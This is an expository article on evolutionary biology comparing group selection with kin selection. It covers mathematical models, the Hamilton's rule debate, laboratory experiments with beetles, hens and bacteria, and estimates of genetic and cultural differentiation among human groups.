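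In the extreme case where R equals P, no amount of competition between groups can sustain cooperation, because all-cooperator groups have no advantage over all-defector groups. This is true even if groups with an even mix earn far more than either.

The same limit applies to the Hawk-Dove game, in which T > R > S > P. Here a cooperator does better than a defector when most of the group defects, so the two types coexist even without competition between groups. With T = 2.5, R = 1.5, S = 1 and P = 0, selection within groups leads to 50% cooperators, but groups earn the most with 87.5%. If K is below 4θ, every group settles at 50%. If K is above 4θ, groups are spread between 50% and 100%, and very strong competition between groups brings most of them to about 75%, still below 87.5%.

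Assortment can remove the shortfall in cooperators. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) adds a probability r that individuals interact with their own type. In its model, the most common group under unlimited competition has fewer cooperators than the best group when r is low, but above a certain r both consist only of cooperators. In the table's Prisoner's Dilemma, if individuals meet their own type with probability r and a random groupmate otherwise, all-cooperator groups earn the most once r reaches 1/2.

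Cooney and Mori also let groups play different games. The kind of group with the largest value of KR − θ(T − R) takes over, provided it can sustain cooperation. Suppose K is 2, θ is 1 and P is 1 for both kinds. Groups with T = 5 and R = 3 have a value of 4, while groups with T = 2.7 and R = 2.5 have a value of 4.8 and replace them. All-cooperator groups earn less in the second game, but they last much longer because a player gains so little by defecting.

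### Contests between pairs of groups

In these models a group's copying rate depends only on its own members, but the outcome of a war or a contest over land depends on both sides. Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, assume that groups meet in random pairs. One wins, with a probability that depends on the share of cooperators in both groups, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

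They proved that defectors still take over a Prisoner's Dilemma if contests are too rare. Their formula for the contest rate at which cooperators begin to last is a conjecture, but it agrees well with numerical solutions. In those solutions, the all-cooperator group again limits what the population can achieve, even when contests are extremely frequent.

The outcome is very different in a Stag Hunt, where R > T > P > S and cooperation is stable within a group once it is common. Tit-for-tat against always-defect is such a game when b/c > 1/w. Alexiou and Cooney proved that any amount of pairwise competition between groups then leads to full cooperation, as long as some groups start with enough cooperators for cooperation to spread within them. Even weak competition is enough because groups can maintain either full cooperation or full defection by themselves, so competition doesn't have to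 offset a constant loss of cooperators.

Punishment might help produce a lasting mix that includes cooperators. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson simulated groups that included altruistic punishers, who cooperate and also give up some of their own payoff to harm defectors. Punishment and group conflict together sustained cooperation in cases where punishment alone could not. Cooney (2024) studied the same combination in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, using equations for very large populations.

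Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and whenever a punisher meets a defector, each loses 0.5. In a group of punishers, a defector gains only 0.5 by not cooperating, instead of 1, while an all-punisher group still earns 2 because it has nobody to punish. By Cooney and Mori's threshold, the value of K that punishers need therefore falls from θ/2 to θ/4.

Punishment also lowers the average payoff in mixed groups, from 1 to 0.75 when punishers and defectors are equal in number. Boyd and colleagues had found that cooperation increased with the strength of punishment and decreased with its cost. In Cooney's model, when payoffs decide the contests between groups, strengthening punishment can lower the long-run average payoff before raising it. A higher cost of punishing can even lead to more punishers, though at a lower average payoff, perhaps because it puts groups with many defectors at a greater disadvantage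 in contests. When group victory depends on the number of cooperative members, as in the simulations by Boyd and colleagues, Cooney's results are close to theirs.

### Mutation, migration and finite numbers

The lasting mix in Luo and Mattingly's equation is fragile because it depends on groups that are almost free of defectors. If a small fraction of cooperators' offspring become defectors, an all-cooperator group starts to decline immediately. At a mutation rate of 0.001 per unit of time, defectors become a majority in it after about 7 units. Migration has the same effect.

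Adding even slight mutation or migration to the equation makes the lasting mix temporary, because the highest share of cooperators in any group can then only fall. Copying a group preserves its share of cooperators, and nothing else in the equation raises that share above the highest existing level. Defectors eventually take over, however strong the competition between groups, though reverse mutations may supply a few cooperators.

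Cooperation can persist despite mutation and migration if something keeps producing highly cooperative groups. In groups of limited size, drift or random splitting does this. In simulations by Ispolatov and colleagues where group splitting came before group death, cooperation was highest without payoff-based choice among all groups if splits were very random or selection within groups was weak.

Several models keep this randomness while letting the number of groups grow without limit. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) studies a limit in which the composition of each group still fluctuates by chance. Older work, starting with an equation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, combines competition between groups with drift, mutation and migration. Cooney reports that Ogura and Shimakura proved that solutions of Kimura's equation converge to lasting distributions.

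*Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) models small groups with generations that don't overlap. Each new group descends from a parent group, chosen with probability proportional to its members' average fitness. Within the parent group, fitter individuals are more likely to be chosen as parents of the new members. Some individuals then change groups. If everyone does, the model becomes Wilson's trait-group model, in which rare strong altruists cannot spread. With less migration, they can spread if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is high enough. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) extends the analysis to lasting mixes of the two types, including cases where groups vary in size and migration rates depend slightly on an individual's type.

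The outcome also depends on whether the number of groups is finite. If a thousand very large groups start with evenly spread shares of cooperators, the best one has about 0.1% defectors. Because no group has a higher share of cooperators, Luo and Mattingly's equation leads to defection in the end. If the groups are also finite in size, chance can produce all-cooperator groups, but without mutation one type must eventually die out everywhere.

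Luo and Mattingly sketch an argument, without a full proof, that the population stays close to the equation's lasting mix for a time that grows without limit as the number and size of groups increase. This also requires selection within groups and selection between groups to be of similar strength. If selection within groups is very weak and selection between groups is strong, copies of the group that started with the most cooperators take over, and no mix remains.

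## Whether group selection differs from kin selection

Members of a group often share recent ancestors, so group selection and kin selection can look like the same process. But Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection in their group-splitting model as a distinct process, and wondered how anyone could derive the model's rule with kin selection methods. The usual kin selection methods test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, but evolutionary stability does not determine the outcome in a finite population.

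### Deriving the group-splitting rule from relatedness

Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) answered them in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*. They used François Rousset's methods for finite populations to test whether a mutant that helps slightly more than the residents is more likely to take over than a neutral one. They kept all the assumptions of the original model, including that births are much more frequent than group divisions and migrations, so selection acts on two time scales.

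On the short time scale, individuals reproduce and die within a group that neither divides nor receives migrants. Helpers compete only with the groupmates they help. Lehmann and colleagues show that whether selection favors helping then depends only on how it affects the helper's own fitness. Helping lowers that fitness, so selection opposes it.

On the long time scale, groups divide and exchange migrants so rarely that by the time either happens, all members of a group descend from a single ancestor. Relatedness r between groupmates is then 1, so Hamilton's rule, rb > c, becomes b > c. Without migration, the helpers' advantage is b − c, the same as that of an all-cooperator group at each stage of competition in the original derivation.

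Adding the effects on the two time scales gives exactly the condition that Traulsen and Nowak had found for weak selection:

b/c > 1 + (n + mz)/(m − 2 − z/n)

Here z is the average number of migrants a group sends out in its lifetime. If n and m are both large, the condition simplifies to b/c > 1 + z + n/m. The full condition is stricter in small populations. With ten groups of ten, b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.59 migrants per group lifetime under the full condition and 1 under the simplified one.

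The relatedness of 1 is consistent with m/(m + n), the value that makes Hamilton's rule match the simple rule without migration, because m/(m + n) is an average over all the stages of competition a cooperator's lineage has to pass through. The lineage first passes through about n stages of competition within its group, where all its help goes to rivals, which has the same effect as a relatedness of 0. It then passes through about m stages of competition between groups, where relatedness is 1.

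### A second life cycle

Most kin selection models assume that generations do not overlap, so Lehmann and colleagues also analyzed a model of that kind. All adults produce many young at the same time and then die. The young from each group form new groups of n members, and a group whose members are more fertile on average forms more of them. The new groups compete for the m places in the population. Each survivor then moves to another group with probability λ. The condition for helping to spread is

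b/c > 1 + 2nλ + n/m

The term 2nλ replaces z, which was λ/s in the group-splitting model. Each group sends out nλ migrants per generation on average. The 2 appears because two groupmates come from the same parent group only if neither has moved, and the chance that either has moved is about 2λ. If there are very many groups, the condition is Hamilton's rule with r = 1/(1 + 2nλ), the same relatedness that Schonmann and colleagues give for weak selection.

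Migration does less harm in this life cycle because groups compete in every generation. With 100 groups of ten and λ = 0.001, b/c must be above 1.12. In the group-splitting model with s = 0.001, a group sends out one migrant on average before it divides, and b/c must be above 2.1.

Lehmann and colleagues expect the same inequality to hold in many other life cycles, as long as the migration term is the "effective number of migrants" and groups compete at random across the whole population. Local competition would introduce the cancellation effect.

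Lehmann and colleagues argue that kin selection operates whenever interacting individuals share a more recent ancestor than random members of the population do. This is true of groupmates in both life cycles, so they conclude that group selection is not a separate mechanism and that calling it one "will only bring confusion".

Biologists on both sides accept that group selection and kin selection make the same prediction when each act of help adds a fixed amount to fitness. They disagree about what counts as kin selection, which approach is more useful, and whether Hamilton's rule still describes the causes of selection when the effects of helping do not simply add up.

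### Shared genes and shared ideas

Traulsen and Nowak's model can also describe cultural evolution, in which the members of a group need not be genetic relatives. They saw this as a reason to distinguish group selection from kin selection.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection-inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, considers two uses of the word "kin" legitimate. One reserves it for genetic relatives. The other treats an idea like a gene, so that two people who learned it from the same person share it by descent. But if people who already hold the same norms seek each other out, they do not share those norms by descent, and he does not regard their cooperation as analogous to kin selection.

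He also distinguishes kin selection, which is a process, from Hamilton's rule, which is an inequality that may or may not predict the result of that process.

| Why cooperators meet cooperators | Effects of helping add up | Effects of helping do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Common descent | kin selection, and the rule works | kin selection, but the rule can fail |
| Another cause | not kin selection, but the rule works | not kin selection, and the rule can fail |

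In the right-hand column, b and c have their ordinary meanings, the benefit and cost of an act. Redefining them can always make the rule work, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is worth doing.

### Equivalent descriptions

David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober accepted that Hamilton's rule can describe group selection but argued that group selection is still real. They warned of an "averaging fallacy". In the earlier example of two groups of ten, cooperators had more offspring on average across both groups, so cooperation can look like an individual advantage even though defectors did better within each group. Describing selection at two levels shows this conflict.

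Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner replied to Wilson in 2008, in *Social semantics: how useful has group selection been?* They argued that kin selection models are easier to build and to apply to particular species, and that decades of research had shown that the group approach was less productive. They also thought the language of group selection had caused confusion and wasted effort.

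Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, agree that theorists have developed kin selection further and that field biologists have used it more. Unlike the two-level Price equation, kin selection also does not require individuals to belong to separate groups, so it is easier to apply to networks in which everyone has a different set of neighbours. But if two theories make the same predictions, evidence for one cannot count against the other. Kin selection's longer record of successful predictions is therefore a reason to use it, but does not show that group selection is rare.

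Kramer and Meunier think kin selection and multilevel selection are useful for different things. Researchers who use kin selection usually look for the behaviour a population will settle on. Those who use multilevel selection more often measure how strongly selection is currently acting within and between groups.

One description may also fit the causes better. Some genes get into more than their fair share of an animal's eggs or sperm but harm the animal. Kramer and Meunier suggest describing this as selection at two levels, on genes and on individuals. Kin selection seems more natural for relatives who meet in pairs and then separate. They find the choice much less clear for ants, termites and social bees, the animals at the centre of the dispute.

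The choice of theory also affects which traits biologists call adaptations of a group, so two biologists can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a group is adapted. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen use the term "group adaptation" only if selection maximizes the group's success and conflict within the group is absent, as among clones, or completely suppressed. Supporters of multilevel selection often also include traits that are a compromise between selection within groups and selection between groups, especially if selection between groups is stronger.

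### The 2010 dispute about insect societies

In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published a paper in *Nature* on eusociality, in which most members of a colony raise offspring that are not their own. They argued that Hamilton's rule holds only under restrictive assumptions and that ordinary population genetics can explain eusociality without it. More than 100 biologists signed a reply the next year. In *Inclusive Fitness*, van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016) quote Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's claim that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and the replying biologists' claim that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness.

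Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also questioned the importance of relatedness. They modelled a gene that makes daughters stay and work in their mother's nest. Whether it spread depended on how the queen's rates of egg-laying and death changed as the colony grew. They then imagined thousands of insect species with the same genetic system, only some of which would become eusocial, and concluded that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality".

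Liao, Rong and Queller later studied models in which relatedness varied. According to *The kin selection argument continues, with those denying its importance holding firm* (2015), a critical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Nowak and Allen replied that the 2010 paper never said that relatedness does not matter in general. Their narrower claim is reasonable, since a factor that is the same in every species cannot explain why species differ. But comparing species with the same relatedness does not test what happens when relatedness changes, so it cannot show that relatedness is unimportant.

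### What b and c mean

Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues trace the disagreement about generality to two ways of defining b and c. The two definitions give the same values in the donation game, but different values if the effect of helping depends on what the recipient does.

Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1, and each partner gains a further 1 when both cooperate. Two cooperators then get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 1. Two defectors get 0 each. Let r be 1/4, so that a quarter of an individual's partners are certain to share its strategy and the rest are random. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator's average payoff is 1.5x − 0.5 and a defector's is 0.75x. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

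The counterfactual method, which Samuel Karlin and Carlo Matessi used in the 1980s, compares what happened with what would have happened if an individual had acted differently. A cooperator with a cooperating partner would have gained nothing by defecting, and its partner would have got 2 less. A cooperator with a defecting partner would have gained 1 by defecting, and its partner would have got 1 less. On average, rb is larger than c for cooperators once they make up 47% of the population.

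The same calculation for a defector who might have cooperated gives a threshold of 80%. Between 47% and 80%, cooperators seem to be right to cooperate and defectors right to defect, and neither threshold is the true one. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues describe a version of the method that avoids this inconsistency, but that version can still predict the wrong direction of selection.

The regression method treats b and c as slopes. It fits a linear equation to the population, with fitness explained by an individual's own strategy and its partner's. The slope for the individual's own strategy is −c, and the slope for its partner's is b. In the example, the fitted values are:

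| Share of cooperators | c | b | rb | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 1.32 | 0.33 | falls |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.38 | falls |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.68 | 0.42 | rises |

With these definitions, rb > c always gives the right direction of selection, whatever the game. This is why van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, says that the regression version cannot be violated. But the cost in the table falls by more than half as cooperators become more common, even though the consequences of cooperating with a given partner don't change.

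Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, argue that the regression method also confuses correlation with causation. They imagine a trait that makes its bearers seek out successful individuals without affecting them. Successful individuals then have more of these followers, so the regression gives a positive benefit, b, as if the followers had helped them.

Defenders of the general rule reply that it is meant as a common framework for interpreting many different models. Kramer and Meunier add that some critics have compared a narrow version of kin selection with a broad version of group selection. They argue that the two theories are equivalent when defined equally broadly, and that the remaining question is whether such general statements are informative.

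### A counterexample that concerns time

Van Veelen, Burton Simon and Shishi Luo offered a different objection in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness* (2014). They studied a family of models in which the balance between selection within and between groups can vary. Inclusive fitness gives the correct prediction throughout the family only if the definition of relatedness changes whenever the models' parameters do, which they argue leaves relatedness without a meaning. They also show that one can follow the population over time by solving an equation for the whole distribution of groups, but not by using inclusive fitness.

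Luo and Mattingly's equation for very large groups illustrates the difficulty with time. Suppose that in one population, half the groups start with 20% cooperators and half with 80%. In another, 18% of groups have no cooperators, 18% have only cooperators, and 64% are half cooperators. In both populations, cooperators make up half of all individuals and 36% of the variation lies between groups, so relatedness is the same. The cooperators' share also changes at the same rate at first.

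In the long run, however, cooperators take over the second population, which includes groups made up only of cooperators, and defectors take over the first. Relatedness measures how unevenly cooperators are distributed among groups now, but it does not distinguish a group with a few defectors from a group with none.

One could recalculate relatedness at every moment, and Hamilton's rule in its regression form would then give the right direction of selection each time. But the new values depend on how the groups have changed, which the rule does not predict. The usual two-level Price equation has the same weakness, since it also describes one step at a time. The objection therefore applies to short-term accounts of group selection as well as to kin selection.

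Critics do not accept all of these arguments. David Queller argued in 1992 that inclusive fitness and multilevel selection have the same limitations, because both rest on the same kind of genetics. *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended* (Birch and Marshall, 2014) upholds his analysis against a challenge by van Veelen and colleagues.

### A family of Hamilton's rules

In 2025, van Veelen proposed a way to keep both the generality of the regression method and the ordinary meaning of benefits and costs. He starts from the fact that the Price equation remains exact if fitted values replace the actual fitnesses, provided that the fitted equation contains a constant and a linear term for the individual's own trait. Least-squares fitting leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every term in the equation, so the replacement does not change the covariance between fitness and the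 trait. The fitted equation can include any number of other terms, and each choice of terms gives its own version of the Price equation and of Hamilton's rule.

Let g be an individual's level of cooperation and h its partner's. If the fitted equation has only g in it, the rule is that a trait spreads if it raises its bearer's fitness, or 0 > c. Adding h gives rb > c. Adding the product gh, which allows for an extra effect when both cooperate, gives a rule that Queller published in 1985:

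r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

Here r₀₁ is ordinary relatedness, b₀₁ is the ordinary benefit, and b₁₁ is the extra benefit when both partners cooperate. If individuals either cooperate fully or not at all, r₁₁ is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. In the example, c, b₀₁ and b₁₁ now stay at 1 whatever the share of cooperators, and only r₁₁ changes with that share. Since r₀₁ is 1/4, r₁₁ must be above 3/4 for cooperation to be favoured, which happens when cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population.

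In general, each added term contributes a benefit multiplied by a matching relatedness, and the sum must exceed c. The relatedness for the term gᵏhˡ is the covariance of gᵏhˡ with g, divided by the variance of g.

Individuals who can cooperate to different degrees may also need a quadratic term, for example when too much help is less useful than a moderate amount. Suppose that cooperation can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and that a partner's level h adds 4h − 3h² to fitness. Half-hearted help then adds 1.25 and full help adds only 1. An individual's own cooperation costs half its level, so c is 0.5. Half of all partners are certain to have the same level and the rest are random, so r₀₁ is 1/2. The rule is

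4r₀₁ − 3r₀₂ > 0.5

where r₀₂ is the covariance of g with h², divided by the variance of g. Its value depends on how common each level is:

| Individuals at levels 0, 1/2 and 1 | r₀₂ | 4r₀₁ − 3r₀₂ | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.75 | rises |
| one-third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | stays the same |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.58 | 0.25 | falls |

Cooperation increases when most individuals help little and decreases when most help a lot. The ordinary rule also predicts the direction of change correctly in all three populations if one fits a straight line to each. But the fitted benefits are then 1.5, 1 and 0.5, even though help has the same effect in all three.

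Van Veelen argues that biologists should not use rb > c when the effects of helping depend on what the partner does, for the same reason that nobody uses the simplest rule, 0 > c, for altruism. When fitted to data on social traits, 0 > c still gives the right direction of selection, because the slope for an individual's own trait then includes the effect of the help it receives from relatives. But the rule would make a costly act look beneficial to the actor. If the fitted costs and benefits change with the makeup of the population, the equation is probably missing a term.

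When the rule is applied to data, choosing the right terms is a statistical question. In one simulated population, fitness rose with the square of a trait, with no separate linear effect. A fitted quadratic equation gave a linear effect of 0.04 and a quadratic effect of 0.94, close to the true values of 0 and 1, while a straight line gave a linear effect of 0.98. Both versions of the Price equation were exactly true for that population, so being true could not show which one described how the trait affected fitness.

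### Reactions to the general rule

The journal eLife publishes reviews along with its papers. Its editors first rated van Veelen's paper valuable and its analysis convincing, then raised these ratings to "landmark" and "compelling" for the final version. One reviewer said the paper might be a big step towards reconciliation, since one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. The same reviewer doubted that field researchers could estimate so many extra quantities.

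Another reviewer largely agreed with the mathematics but objected to some of the terminology. For example, the reviewer argued that the covariance form of Price's equation was already general, so only the regression form had been generalized. After the revisions, the reviewer considered the paper more valuable and technically sounder.

A third reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no extension. Van Veelen answered that he had said repeatedly that the rule always gives the right direction. His extension lets one choose among the rules that give the right direction, and the second reviewer agreed that the original manuscript had made this clear. The third reviewer did not comment on the revised version, so the published exchange does not show whether the answer persuaded them.

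In a commentary for the same journal, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen, who had co-written the 2013 critique of the regression method, welcomed the framework because it does not assume in advance that the effects of helping are linear. He also pointed out that the new method, like the old one, does not predict the outcome of selection, because the researcher must know how fitness varied before fitting the equation. Predicting the outcome requires a model of how behaviour affects fitness and how individuals come to meet.

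The framework also changes what an experiment can test. Van Veelen says that all 12 studies in a review of explicit tests of Hamilton's rule assumed that the rule could fail even with regression definitions. He argues that researchers should instead find out how fitness depends on behaviour in each species, and then use the rule that fits. Most empirical work on kin selection is less direct and compares cooperation across populations or species with different levels of relatedness. These comparisons can show that relatedness matters, but not which version of the rule applies.

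## Evidence from beetles, hens, microbes and human groups

Biologists can also test selection among groups directly, by letting some groups found new ones and discarding the rest. This has worked repeatedly in the laboratory, often within a few generations. But the experimenter usually forms the groups, keeps them apart and chooses which ones reproduce, and no one does this in nature.

### Beetles selected by population

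Michael Wade reported the best-known early experiment in *Group Selection Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) and in a longer paper the next year. He used red flour beetles, which eat each other's eggs and pupae.

Wade started each treatment with 48 populations of 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, the largest population supplied as many new groups of 16 as it could, then the next largest did the same, until there were 48 new populations. A population of 200 adults could found 12 groups, so a few populations replaced all the others. In another treatment, the smallest populations supplied the founders. For comparison, Wade had each population in another set found exactly one successor, so that selection could act only among individuals within populations.

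The treatments diverged within three or four generations, and the group-selected populations at times differed from the comparison populations by more than 200%. Wade traced the differences to several traits, including fertility and cannibalism. The number of adults in a population depends on how many eggs some beetles lay and how many of those eggs others eat. Choosing whole populations keeps combinations of these traits together, which choosing the most fertile beetles would not do.

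The experiment shows that populations can differ enough in heritable ways to respond to selection, contrary to what many theorists had assumed. But the conditions strongly favoured group selection, because Wade prevented migration, drew each new group from a single parent population, and let only a few populations reproduce. He also selected for the number of adults, not for a behaviour that lowers the individual's own fitness.

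### Hens selected by cage

Egg producers want cages of hens that lay well together, but breeders have usually chosen hens for their individual output. A hen may lay more than its cagemates because it pecks them and keeps them from the food, so breeding from the best layers can make flocks more aggressive. In 1982 William Muir began selecting White Leghorn hens by cage instead. Each cage held hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family based on its performance. He and James Craig published the results in two papers in 1996.

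Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. By the fourth, it was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. The other measures also improved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival over a year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per day from each living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

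Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. Mortality fell so suddenly between the second and third generations that changes in conditions may be partly responsible. Comparison with the unselected hens could not show this because those hens did not share cages.

Muir's experiment is strong evidence that selecting individuals can harm a group and that selecting groups can undo the harm. But Muir formed the groups and decided which would breed, so the experiment is not evidence that flocks in nature compete as units. The hens in a cage were also at least half-sisters, with a relatedness of 1/4 or more, so selection among cages was selection among families, and kin selection describes it equally well.

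### Bacteria that share a product

With bacteria, researchers can measure selection within and across groups at the same time. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009), John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers, the cooperators, released a small molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reached. Making the molecule slowed the producers' growth, while non-producers benefited from it without making any.

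In a medium containing the antibiotic, the producers' share fell in every mixture of the two strains. But mixtures with more producers grew more, and when the mixtures differed enough, the producers' share of the cells across all the mixtures rose. The earlier example of two groups of ten showed the same reversal.

At first the researchers chose the mixtures themselves. They then diluted the bacteria so heavily that only a few cells founded each group, and chance made the groups differ, so that some started with only producers. Natural populations also pass through such bottlenecks, for instance when a few cells reach a new site, so this step resembles nature more closely. The researchers still decided when the groups would grow, mix and form again.

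Cooperators' gains may not last. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* describes the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, which releases pyoverdine, a molecule that collects scarce iron. Populations with more producers grew faster at first, and the producers' overall share rose. As pyoverdine accumulated, extra pyoverdine helped less, and once iron no longer limited growth, it did not help at all. The producers' gain was therefore temporary, as in the groups that never exchanged members.

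Cheaters can also create the differences between groups that help cooperators. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, the shared product protected engineered bacteria from a lethal stress. When cheaters, which did not make the product, spread, the population collapsed. The few survivors then formed small groups that differed by chance, and cooperation could recover. The researchers engineered the strains and applied the stress, but they did not have to dilute the culture to create unequal groups, as Chuang and colleagues did.

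### Mats that learned to reproduce

Paul Rainey and his colleagues have come closest to producing groups that evolve as units. They work with *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in tubes of still liquid, where oxygen soon runs short except at the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders produce a cellulose-based glue that holds the cells together in a floating mat, which gives them access to oxygen. In 2003 Paul and Katrina Rainey showed that "smooth" mutants arise inside the mat and grow faster because they don't make the glue. As they multiply, the mat weakens and sinks.

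In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Benjamin Kerr and Rainey made mats compete to leave new mats, replacing each mat that failed with a copy of a surviving lineage. Under one regime, they removed the smooth cells and founded each new mat with wrinkly cells. Under the other, they founded each new generation with smooth cells, which served as a primitive version of eggs or sperm. A lineage then survived only if its smooth cells could produce wrinkly mutants again.

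When the smooth cells founded the next generation, mats became better at leaving new mats while their cells became worse at growing individually. This did not happen when the researchers removed the smooth cells. The best lineages also evolved a genetic switch that made cells alternate between the two forms. In the terms of the group-splitting model, the mats' success no longer came simply from faster reproduction by their members.

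In *Experimental Evolution of Evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Rainey again required lineages to alternate between producing cellulose and not producing it, and replaced those that failed. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, which let its cells change form quickly. This helped the lineage survive because lineages that could not change in time disappeared, even though a high mutation rate does not help a cell already well suited to its surroundings.

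In these experiments the mats and the cheaters arise on their own, but the researchers supply the separate tubes, the timetable, and the rule that a surviving lineage replaces a failed one. Rainey has suggested that reeds in a pond might provide similar conditions, since each reed could support a separate mat and cells from successful mats could colonize reeds where others had sunk. This is a hypothesis about how multicellular life might have begun, and nobody has yet shown that it happened.

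### How much human groups differ

Human groups form, compete and split without an experimenter, but they may not differ enough for selection among them to matter. The usual measure of this difference is FST, the share of all variation in a trait or gene that lies between groups. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* explains that it resembles the R² of a statistical model. If FST is near 0, each group is about as varied as the whole population. If it is near 1, the members of each group are nearly identical. In the example of two groups of ten, with 8 and 2 cooperators, FST is 0.36.

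In large groups, the earlier condition for cooperators to gain simplifies to

b/c > 1/FST

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of the variation would have to lie between groups.

*Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles, 2006) collected 13 estimates of genetic differentiation between groups of recent hunter-gatherers in Africa, Australia, Siberia and New Guinea. The estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.170, with a median of 0.076. Sewall Wright had guessed a value of about 0.02 for human groups, which Bowles says would rule out competition between groups as an important force. For ten of the 13 estimates, b/c would have to be above 10 for altruism to spread.

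The result depends on which groups are competing. Among the Aka of Central Africa, FST is 0.042 between villages in the same group but 0.097 between villages from the whole population. The lowest of the 13 estimates, 0.007, is for local groups of !Kung, while the estimate for local groups across southern Africa is 0.081. The higher values matter only if most conflicts are between people with different languages and customs.

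Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, thought Bowles's median was too high. Some of his estimates used DNA inherited only from mothers or only from fathers. If mainly women move between groups, for example, the groups differ more in their Y chromosomes than in the rest of the genome. Many of the groups also lived too far apart to have fought each other.

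They compared pairs of groups living up to 500 km apart, using genetic markers inherited from both parents. The average FST was 0.005 for 253 pairs of hunter-gatherer groups, and only 0.4% of the pairs reached Bowles's median. The average was higher, at 0.013, for pairs with unrelated languages, but there were only 14 of these. Pairs of food-producing groups averaged 0.015.

Langergraber and colleagues note that highly varied markers lower FST, because it cannot be large when each group contains a great deal of variation. They therefore also used D, a measure without this limit. The hunter-gatherers' average was still no higher than that of chimpanzees living close to each other.

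In *Culture Rather Than Genes Provides Greater Scope* (2009), Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared genetic differences between neighbouring countries with differences in answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, Khan used their median figures to calculate that the benefit to the group, after subtracting the cooperator's cost, must be 14.15 times that cost for culture and 311.5 times for genes. These ratios correspond to FST values of about 0.066 and 0.003, and b/c is higher by 1 in each case because b includes the cost.

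| Groups compared | FST | b/c must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, hunter-gatherers (Bowles's median) | 0.076 | 13 |
| Genes, hunter-gatherers (Langergraber and colleagues) | 0.005 | 200 |
| Genes, hunter-gatherers with unrelated languages (same study) | 0.013 | 77 |
| Genes, chimpanzees (same study) | 0.014 | 71 |
| Genes, neighbouring countries (Bell and colleagues) | 0.003 | 312 |
| Values and beliefs, neighbouring countries (Bell and colleagues) | 0.066 | 15 |

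Akdeniz and van Veelen object that calculations like these assume every group competes equally with every other. They argue that if groups compete mainly with their neighbours, cooperators need a higher b/c than the calculations give.

The genetic estimates also come from genes that are not under selection, and a gene for cooperation might be distributed differently. Bowles simulated strong selection against cooperators and found that FST for such a gene could rise for tens of generations before falling. New groups formed by splitting would keep raising it.

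When a group splits, it can sort people by type very effectively if they choose whom to leave with. Suppose a founder wants only companions of the same type but can recognise types only 10% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random. Bowles calculated that even if the original group is infinitely large, the two new groups will differ as much as random groups of 100 people. If the founder recognises types with probability a, the equivalent group size is 1/a². Among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, villages tend to split along family lines, and one study found that this had the same effect as making the village four times smaller.

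Genetic data already reflect groups splitting along family lines, so such splitting does not justify a higher estimate of how concentrated cooperators are. If people choose companions for being cooperative, cooperators could be more concentrated than the data suggest. But keeping defectors out is a service to the group that burdens whoever provides it, and a cooperator may prefer to leave it to others.

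### War among hunter-gatherers

A b/c of 13 is implausible for most everyday help, and Bowles did not claim it was common. He argued that cooperation could instead spread by helping groups survive wars and disasters. In his model, each group has some chance of facing a decisive contest in each generation. Losing groups disappear, and winning groups double in size and split in two.

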